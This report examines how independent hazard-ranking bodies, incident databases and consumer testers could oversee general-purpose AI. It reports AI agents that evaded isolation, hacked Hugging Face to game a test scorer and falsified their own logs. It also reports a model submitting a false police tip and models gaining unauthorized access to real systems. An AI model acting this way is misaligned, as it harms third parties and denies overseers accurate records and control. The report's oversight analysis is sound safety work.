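# What independent hazard-ranking bodies can contribute to oversight of general-purpose AI

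## Bodies that rank hazards and the AI systems they would judge

ECRI is an American nonprofit that tests medical devices, investigates accidents involving them and advises hospitals on safety. Since 2008 it has published an annual list of the ten technology hazards it thinks health care should deal with first. The 2026 list puts the misuse of AI chatbots first, ahead of sudden losses of hospital computer systems and of substandard or fake medical products, according to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. The hazard covers ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and similar chatbots. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from text and compose an answer by predicting which words should come next.

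AI had appeared on ECRI's list before, with weak governance of AI in medical technology ranked fifth in 2024 and AI risks ranked first in 2025, Healthcare Dive noted. AI chatbots topped the 2026 list, though they are not medical devices, as ECRI's Rob Schluth remarked at a webinar described in *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* (2026), from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has authorized more than 1,500 devices that include some AI. None uses generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, and the agency does not regulate commercial chatbots, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on regulating generative AI in medical devices, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*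 (Reuter, 2026) reported hundreds of replies. General-use chatbots are still not medical devices, but more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites.

ECRI reviewed the evidence and told hospitals which hazards to worry about first. It had no legal power over the chatbots and did not need their makers' permission. Consumer testers and incident databases do comparable work elsewhere. It is unclear how much of this could carry over to the most capable AI systems, because outsiders see little of how companies build them and the worst dangers may not have appeared yet.

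### Hazards, risks and near misses

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as a fault, a design feature or a way of using a device that could, in some circumstances, put patients or users at risk. Risk, by contrast, is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

EFSA's *Hazard vs. risk*, a page from the European Union's food safety authority, illustrates the difference with a poisonous mushroom. The mushroom growing in a wood is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely somebody is to eat it and how ill they would get, so it is tiny in a wood that nobody visits and considerable beside a campsite. If a family cooks the mushroom and falls ill, that is an incident, an event in which the hazard caused or contributed to harm. If a guest recognizes it in the pan and throws it out, that is a near miss. Nobody got hurt, but the near miss teaches almost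 as much as the illness would have, and ECRI asks hospitals to report both. (Usage varies. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Health & Safety Essentials* has "accident" for the harmful event and puts "incident" with the near misses.)

Chatbots qualify under the last part of ECRI's definition, the way of using a device. As the Betsy Lehman Center points out, the trouble comes from how people understand and rely on chatbots, and ECRI does not claim that they are dangerous in themselves. A chatbot can therefore be a hazard on a hospital ward even when it works as its maker intended. ECRI picks the hazards it judges most urgent, so the one it ranks first need not be the most frequent or the most severe, or cause the most injuries.

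### Four kinds of body

Independent bodies differ most in what they judge. ECRI ranks kinds of danger and deliberately leaves out problems with particular models or suppliers, so a hospital can learn from ECRI's list that it needs rules for chatbots, but not which chatbot gives the worst answers.

Consumer testers judge products and identify them by name. The American tester Consumer Reports says in *Making Conversation* that it drops bike helmets on anvils. In Britain, Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools, had its experts rate the answers and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Meta AI came last with 55.

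Incident databases record events. The AI Incident Database lists occasions on which AI systems went wrong, from problems with self-driving cars to a book on machine learning with made-up citations. Safety indexes judge companies. The AI Safety Index of December 2025 gives them letter grades, and The Independent reported that none got better than a D for existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole.

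In this report, a "hazard-ranking body" is an organization, independent of the makers of what it assesses, that gathers evidence of danger and publishes a priority order, a rating or a warning. The databases are borderline cases because they gather evidence more than they rank hazards.

Certifiers check only whether a product meets a written standard, usually before it goes on sale. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organization, lets manufacturers put its UL mark on products that pass. The mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of AI companies. Certification is voluntary, and manufacturers apply and pay for it where buyers avoid products without the mark. For the European CE mark, manufacturers may declare for themselves that a product complies if they have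 tested it against the common standards and accept legal responsibility, but high-risk products also need a review by an accredited outside assessor.

An auditor examines an organization's records, activities and claims from the inside, to assure others that the claims are true or that the organization meets a standard. This requires the organization's cooperation. ECRI did not need such cooperation to type questions into a chatbot.

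Certifiers and auditors need standards to check against, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing frontier AI as still nascent. A hazard-ranking body can start without a standard, which is probably its biggest practical advantage in a young field. This is also a weakness, because a company that dislikes its ranking can fairly ask what standard it failed.

### Why general-purpose AI strains the old methods

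General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use. A chatbot is general-purpose AI, but a Waymo self-driving car is not, because it is built only to drive. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including models that nobody outside the company has used yet. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is no more than one year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests, so a system that does not improve stops qualifying as others advance.

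HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a generative AI system takes open-ended requests, does many tasks and can give different answers to similar questions. That makes it harder to test than a bike helmet, which has one agreed purpose and can be tested on an anvil as a reasonable stand-in for the road. ECRI found that even a question seemingly unrelated to medicine, such as which supplies to buy, can lead to harm to a patient or to staff. The FDA concedes that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reported. The agency is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify, with exams, supervision and public reporting.

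A tester therefore has to choose a sample of questions, and the maker can dispute that choice. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, faulted Google's AI search for missing signs of suicidal thinking and eating disorders. Google replied that the queries were few, ambiguous and contrived, and that it could not reproduce the findings, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Google's objection has some merit, because a contrived sample is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a failure. It is less convincing as a reason to doubt that the failures are real, since both search features tested recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had been out of service since 2023, which is a bad answer even to an artificial question.

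The second difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a helmet, keeps changing after people start using it, often without notice. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A company can leave the underlying model alone and still change its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, or the rules that route questions to different models. Some of these changes may apply only to certain users or at certain times of day. An assessor's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and companies often update their systems without letting outside assessors re-examine them.

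The same question can also get different answers on different runs, even when nothing has changed. Google could not reproduce the test results, and an outsider cannot tell whether this ordinary variation explains the failure or whether something had changed in between. A score like Meta AI's 55 should therefore carry an expiry date. ECRI's approach holds up better because a warning about relying on chatbots for medical advice does not depend on any one version.

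Incident reporting begins only after harm has occurred, and historically much safety law has too. Brundage and colleagues recall that the US began requiring drugs to be approved before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people, and that it tightened aviation standards after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Some of the harms that people fear from frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons or a system that humans can no longer control, have not happened yet and are so severe that it would be unwise to wait for a first incident.

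There are precedents for acting earlier. Aviation industry leaders pushed for the federal law of 1926 because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential unless the government raised safety standards. ECRI's 2026 list ranked hospitals' unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event, a sudden loss of computer systems, second, and a hospital can be unprepared for an outage it has never had. The comparison is limited because other hospitals have had outages and can describe them. No such record exists for the gravest AI dangers, so a ranking would have to rely on tests, near misses and argument.

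### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues identify four categories of risk for which an AI company can bear direct responsibility. A hazard-ranking body could use these categories to decide what to examine.

- **Intentional misuse.** Somebody uses the system to do harm, for example to mount a cyberattack, commit fraud or develop a weapon. Outsiders can test for part of this. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys found eight of ten popular chatbots willing to help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.
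- **Unintended behavior.** The system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. The category runs from plain errors to systems that resist human control.
- **Information security.** Somebody steals or tampers with the company's data or its models. A thief who gets a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the company's safeguards.
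- **Emergent social phenomena.** Harm grows out of the relationship between people and the system, as with emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis or encouragement of self-harm.

By "misuse" of chatbots, ECRI mostly means well-meaning people trusting a tool for a purpose it does not suit, whereas Brundage and colleagues reserve their misuse category for malicious actors. Under their scheme, ECRI's top hazard would fall mainly under unintended behavior, because the answers are wrong, and partly under the social category, because people have come to rely on them.

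The paper checks its scheme against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The scheme covered all of them except those about AI outside the frontier category, like Waymo's cars, and those with no very significant harm, like the invented citations. This is decent evidence that the categories fit the harms people report, though it cannot show that they will fit future ones. The scheme leaves out slow structural changes, such as the loss of skills as people hand their analytical work to AI. An auditor may have to exclude these changes, since it is hard to audit one company for a change across society, but a body that ranks hazards could include them.

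Existing rules cover the four categories unevenly. According to the paper, the leading companies' own policies, the California and New York laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security fully. The company policies and the European code cover the social category only partly, and the two state laws don't cover it at all. Yet social harms happen to ordinary users of products on sale, the setting that best suits consumer testers and people who collect reports of harm. This looks like the easiest gap for these bodies to start filling.

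The table shows what each kind of body could try to judge in two cases, a chatbot already in public use and a frontier risk from the second category.

| What the body judges | A chatbot that people ask for medical advice | An unreleased model that acts against its operators' wishes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of danger | Whether reliance on chatbots deserves attention ahead of other hospital hazards | Whether internal use of powerful models deserves attention ahead of other AI dangers |
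| Products | Which chatbots give harmful answers to a set of medical questions | Whether the company's released models show similar behavior |
| Companies | Whether the maker has safeguards for health questions | Whether the company has a credible plan for keeping control |
| Events | Cases in which a patient came to harm after someone followed a chatbot's answer | Harm or near misses that the company or its staff disclose |

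The tasks in the chatbot column are mostly ones these bodies already do. Those in the other column, which covers internal models, are hardest for the product tester because there is nothing to buy. It could test a related public model, but the result can mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may run internal tools with wider permissions than its public product has, so a clean result for the public product may be weak evidence about the internal one. A company index can grade only as much of a plan as the company reveals. A ranking body is better placed because it can name a danger without testing a particular product, but it still needs evidence. Nurses and patients can supply some about a chatbot, but when an internal model deletes the wrong files, the only witnesses may be the company's employees.

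## How incident reports are collected and investigated

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network relies on people to report problems they notice with medical devices and other health technology. When an infusion pump gives a patient the wrong dose, for example, the nurse, the technician who services the pump and sometimes the patient can see that something went wrong. The network has taken reports since 1972, free and in confidence, and ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate every one.

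### From the ward to the alert

Suppose a nurse comes on shift and finds a pump delivering a night's worth of painkiller in an hour. She stops it in time, so this is a near miss, and she files a report. Triage means deciding how quickly the report needs attention. A report of a fault that could recur in another hospital tomorrow goes ahead of one about a cracked case.

Whoever handles the reports also has to remove duplicates, because the nurse, the technician and the hospital's risk manager might each report the same incident, which could then be counted as three failures. If three hospitals report the same fault, however, that is a pattern, which is what investigators most want to find. They then look for the cause. A part may have worn out, or the keypad may make it easy to type 50 instead of 5.0. A worn part needs replacing, but a bad keypad is a danger in every hospital that owns the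 model, however well the staff maintain it.

According to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, if ECRI believes that a specific hazard exists, it notifies the manufacturer, encourages a correction and tells the person who reported the problem what it learned. It adds the report to its databases and may publish an alert. It sends hazard reports to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators, with advice on reducing the danger. The incident reports it receives also help ECRI staff choose topics for the annual list. ECRI cannot order a recall, so its alerts only help if others act on them.

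Some of this works poorly for AI. A hospital can set aside a faulty pump for an engineer to inspect, but a chatbot may have changed by the next morning, and even an unchanged one may answer differently. A useful report therefore needs at least the exact question, the answer, the time and the version. The bigger problem is noticing the error in the first place. A pump that empties too fast is obvious, but a consultation summary that leaves out an allergy reads as smoothly as a correct one.

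Hospital staff fail to report even obvious faults. ECRI ranked under-reporting tenth on its hazard list for 2023. TechNation reported at the time that a long-serving clinical engineer often found broken equipment still in use. It also reported that a clinician, when asked about one device problem, said staff saw it all the time but had found a workaround. If staff don't also report the fault, a workaround protects only their own ward, because people elsewhere don't learn about the problem.

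### What confidentiality buys and what it hides

Fear also keeps people from reporting errors, because a nurse's written account of her own mistake may become evidence in a patient's lawsuit. Congress tried to remove that fear with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which set up patient safety organizations (PSOs), federally listed bodies to which care providers can report errors in confidence. ECRI runs one with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which it acquired in 2020. Their PSO has gathered more than 8 million reports, by ECRI's count.

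The Act protects "patient safety work product", roughly the reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a PSO, and the PSO's own analyses. Lawyers cannot normally obtain this material for a lawsuit or use it in court, and journalists cannot get it through freedom-of-information requests. People who knowingly or recklessly disclose it in identifiable form face fines. A hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The exceptions are narrow. In a criminal case, for example, a judge can allow disclosure only after inspecting the material in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that the court cannot reasonably get this evidence elsewhere.

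The protection does not cover original medical records or bills, so an injured patient can still get the chart and sue. A hospital cannot make an existing document confidential by sending the PSO a copy, and it must still give regulators every report that other laws require.

Under this arrangement, a PSO can publish general lessons and anonymous totals, but a patient choosing between two hospitals cannot learn from it which one leaves more surgical sponges inside people. Outside researchers cannot recheck the identifiable cases either. This secrecy is probably justified, because a confidential report that leads to a repair is more useful than no report. The 8 million reports suggest that promising confidentiality encourages reporting, although nobody knows how many would have been submitted without it.

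No federal law gives AI companies a general equivalent of the Act's protection for reports, though companies have shared some incidents under similar informal arrangements. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, includes two that companies shared anonymously. Copying the Act wholesale for AI would be risky because the protected report could be the only evidence of harm. An injured patient has a chart that exists apart from the protected report, but a person harmed by a model that a company runs internally has no comparable record.

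### ECRI's move into AI errors

In August 2026 ECRI extended the Problem Reporting Network to AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report suspected AI errors, wrong outputs and unsafe behavior, including near misses. ECRI's reason was that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools go wrong, or how often the wrong output reaches a patient.

It also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give an error rate, and it counts respondents rather than uses of the tools. But if a third of the people whose job is safety cannot tell whether they have seen an AI error,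 a reporting system will miss many of these errors.

Hospitals need more than a rule that a clinician must check an AI tool's output. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports an example from ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, of an X-ray that an AI tool has helped to interpret. A hospital can require a doctor to look at the image, but it can't learn from a brief glance how often doctors catch serious errors. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide beforehand how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a tool out of use.

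At the same event, in November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had a contract from the FDA to help develop a way to measure how AI-enabled devices perform over time in clinical use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build it. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract value or the names of any hospitals. By then, the reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI.

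The two projects complement each other because a report describes one failure, while continuous measurement can show how many uses went right. But the FDA contract concerns medical devices, and the chatbots at the top of ECRI's 2026 list are not devices, so for now only incident reporting covers them.

### Three public records of AI incidents

Outside health care, the best-known collections are open to anyone and rely mostly on press reports. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, takes submissions from the public. Its editors accept alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, and they group articles about the same event under a single incident.

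The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to collect news articles from around the world, group those that seem to describe the same event, and sort the events by features such as industry and type of harm. To count as an incident, an event must have led to harm, for example to health, human rights, property or critical infrastructure. The OECD also records "hazards", which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. ECRI uses "hazard" to mean a fault or a way of using a product, so the two bodies' hazard counts are not comparable.

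The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, area of risk and severity of harm. It does not collect events itself.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions from the public, mostly press articles | News articles that software collects | Entries in the AI Incident Database |
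| Entry rule | Editors accept alleged harms and near harms involving AI | Software selects events that fit the OECD's definitions | Takes over the database's rule |
| Classification | Several schemes, each covering part of the entries | Automatic | By language model, including severity scores |
| Size | Passed 1,000 incidents in 2025 | Thousands of events | Grows with the AI Incident Database |

The MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database hold the same events, so they cannot confirm each other. The OECD's total is much larger because it collects reports more broadly and uses different rules for deciding when two articles describe the same event, so the larger total is not evidence that AI is more dangerous.

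Relying on published material can also make companies that disclose more look more accident-prone. METR's list of incidents involving AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, includes 24 taken from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that the company publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably has more entries because it discloses more. If a hazard-ranking body ranked companies by published incidents, it would give them a reason to publish less.

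### The missing denominators

Suppose a database holds 300 reports of harm from product A, which has 100 million users, and 30 from product B, which has 1 million. A looks ten times worse by number of reports, but B looks ten times worse by reports per user, with 30 per million users compared with 3 per million for A.

This still assumes that people report the same share of harms for both products. Suppose users report only 1% of the harms from A, a chatbot that people use alone at home, and 20% of those from B, a tool for hospital staff who have a reporting form. A's 300 reports then represent 30,000 harms, and B's 30 reports represent 150. That is 300 harms per million users for A and 150 for B, so A again has the higher rate.

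A is the more dangerous product per user whenever B's harms are more than ten times as likely to be reported as A's. In the example, they are twenty times as likely. No one can tell from the 330 reports alone whether the actual ratio is above or below ten.

A ranking body could ask companies for usage figures, preferably the number of conversations or tasks, since one user may ask a single question a month and another fifty a day. It could also survey a random sample of users about harms, including ones they never reported, to estimate the share of harms that get reported. Until it has this information, it should treat a count of reports as a reason to investigate a product but not use it to rank products. A single well-documented report can still justify a warning, because showing that a pump's keypad is dangerous does not require knowing how often it causes harm.

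### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Most AI incident reports lead to no investigation, because outsiders have no way to find the cause. The main exception so far followed an event in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running inside OpenAI and the main model was internal, so tests just before a public release could not have caught the problem.

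Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR was not paid, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

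OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor sample for learning what the agents generally did. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the new set was, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

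METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined in although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The test therefore contributed to the incident, much as a badly designed keypad contributes to an overdose.

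METR also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. This occurred in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and METR could not rule out subtler cases. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to consider whether the system altered its own log, which is rarely a concern in other accident investigations.

In its investigation, METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI agents to read much of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The agreed period ran from June 26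 to July 13, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI later traced the behavior behind the break-in to May.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in METR's private report to the company. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

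Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum that regularly discusses AI safety, disagreed about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators back for more data, and that the result was much better than the company's account alone.

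The critics are right to object to the terms METR worked under. METR admits it worried that a tough report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. But the others are right that the result was useful, because the public would know less about what the agents were trying to do if METR had not asked for better data. METR had been asking for a more regular arrangement since July. Companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

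### The Philadelphia tip

Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model claimed to recall someone matching the description near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had forbidden it to buy things, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

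Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the incident, and told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was slight because the tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

The police had the tip in their records for all 81 days but had no indication that a machine had written it. Only Anthropic could make that connection. People affected by an AI agent often don't know that one is involved, so they can't report it the way a nurse can report a pump. The public databases could not have listed the case before October either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, omits the names of the affected organizations,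 partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In another case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident, from January, before METR had read any of the material. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

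Companies also have reasons to delay reporting. ABC News noted that the Hugging Face break-in prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI. The 2005 Act shields hospitals' reports from this kind of consequence. Anthropic disclosed its cases despite the legal risk, but oversight should not have to rely on companies choosing to do so.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of event:

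- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves that term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

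The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and is due to publish anonymized summaries from 2027, a compromise similar to the one for PSOs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. A separate article of the Act covers high-risk AI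 systems, such as those employers use in hiring.

The Philadelphia tip would probably fall under none of these rules, because nobody came to harm. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Nobody was killed or injured, so in California it would count only as deception of the developer. OpenAI could respond that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute at length whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The European rule that cybersecurity breaches be reported within five days seems to fit better.

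These deadlines also start only when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovery, which would have met California's limit had the law applied, but the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Requiring companies to search their own logs regularly would reduce that kind of delay more than a shorter deadline would.

### Harms that have never happened

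By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. (The bound is the value of *p* at which *n* trials without the event would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.) Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse than the four known incidents, so by this rule the chance of something worse is below about six in a billion per transcript.

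The rule depends on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the search caught every case, and finding the same four incidents again is only modest evidence of that. The second is that the trials are independent, which is false when hundreds of agents recruit one another for an attack. The third is that future trials will resemble past ones, but the next model will have abilities that none of the models in the record had. Even at a rate of six in a billion, a company that runs billions of transcripts could have several incidents.

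Incident data are more useful for identifying precursors. According to METR, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. A body that had seen those cases in June could have ranked coordination between agents as a hazard a month before the attack, even without knowing the target. Other dangers may come without such warning. Someone who uses a chatbot to help with a biological weapon will not report it, and the conversations may look much like a student's questions until the weapon is used.

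## How outsiders test AI products already on sale

A ranking body can learn from incident reports about harms that somebody has already noticed. A product tester can look for harms before they occur by asking a chatbot questions whose answers might hurt someone. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs, which every customer has.

### Getting the product and recording the version

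Testers of physical goods prefer to buy them in shops, because a maker that supplies the sample can pick a good one. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an ordinary account on a plan that the public uses. When Which? tested five AI tools on personal finance in 2026, it used the free versions.

The type of account testers use can change a chatbot's answers. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers used teenagers' accounts, with parental controls where the company offered them. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be over 18 and has no version with protections for teenagers, so the researchers tested Claude without any. This makes the comparison between chatbots a little uneven, but a teenager who lied about their age would get the same version of Claude.

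A chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations. In its September 2025 test of six tools, Which? asked each question in a clean browser on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with a UK internet address. After each run the researchers rolled the machine back to a saved starting point, so every tool treated every question as coming from a new British customer. They also kept the text and a video of each search, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

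Recording which version was tested is harder for a chatbot than for a helmet, which has a model number on its label. Common Sense Media could name Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the most specific thing it recorded about ChatGPT, beyond the name ChatGPT-5, was the date of OpenAI's "model spec". That document describes how OpenAI's models should behave, so its date does not identify the model. A careful tester therefore logs the date, time, country, plan and settings for every answer. A record of the settings can settle a later dispute about the results. OpenAI told Which? that when it ran its own tests with web search switched on, ChatGPT's results differed from those in the 2026 investigation.

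### Writing the conversations

Realistic questions show the kind of answers ordinary users are likely to get. Which? used search trends to choose its 15 finance questions. It also prepared a reply in case a chatbot asked for more details, saying that the imaginary mortgage applicant was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved a £10,000 deposit. Without a fixed reply, a tester could easily help one chatbot more than another.

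In the 2025 test, each subject area included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The allowance, which is the most a British saver can put into these tax-free accounts each year, was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. This is a good test question because real savers make the same mistake.

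Experts are most useful where the danger lies in what an answer leaves out. Stanford psychiatrists drew on their experience treating patients to help Common Sense Media write scenarios in which symptoms emerged indirectly and over many messages. The researchers covered 13 mental health conditions, using both isolated messages and long conversations. Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the testing took four months. Chatbots often responded suitably to a single, explicit message, but in longer conversations they lost track of the main concern, missed warning signs and became less safe, which a test made up of single questions would have missed.

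An outside test of a product can also show how the people behind it respond, which examining the underlying language model would not reveal. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. In a simulated crisis, two apps sold to schools, Alongside and Sonar, had a trained person phone the test account's guardian within 15 minutes.

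Adversarial tests deliberately try to make a system fail. In one, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks. They set up accounts in the US and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots, and Perplexity and Meta AI helped nearly every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Such a test shows what someone can get by asking for it, but doesn't measure how often a 13-year-old doing homework would come across anything similar.

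### Repeating the questions

Which? reviewed 228 answers in its 2025 test. Five tools answered all 40 questions, giving 200 answers, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 questions. Which? therefore apparently asked each tool each question once.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing it. A tester who asks ten times still has about a 60% chance of missing it (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60), and needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Asking 40 questions 59 times each on six tools would produce 14,160 answers, a lot of work for the staff of a money helpline. It would be more sensible to repeat the few questions where a wrong answer could injure or ruin someone and ask the rest once.

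Which? scaled up the AI Overviews score to make up for the 12 missing answers and considers it comparable with the others. That is debatable, because if Google's system tends to withhold a summary when a question is difficult, its score of 70 is based on easier questions than the other scores.

### Grading the answers

Graders need a rubric, a written set of criteria for marking. In 2026 Which? gave up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. But a shared rubric does not guarantee agreement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams held by chat, cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement. The graders were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had already graded. In a British clinical exam for doctors, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in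 25 pass-or-fail results.

At least two people should therefore grade each answer separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the tester should publish how far they agreed. A raw percentage can flatter them. If both graders pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

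where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by luck. Graders who agree on 90% of these answers get (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Narrow criteria should help. Two graders will more easily agree on whether an answer told the user to call an ambulance than on how many points out of 20 it deserves for ethical responsibility.

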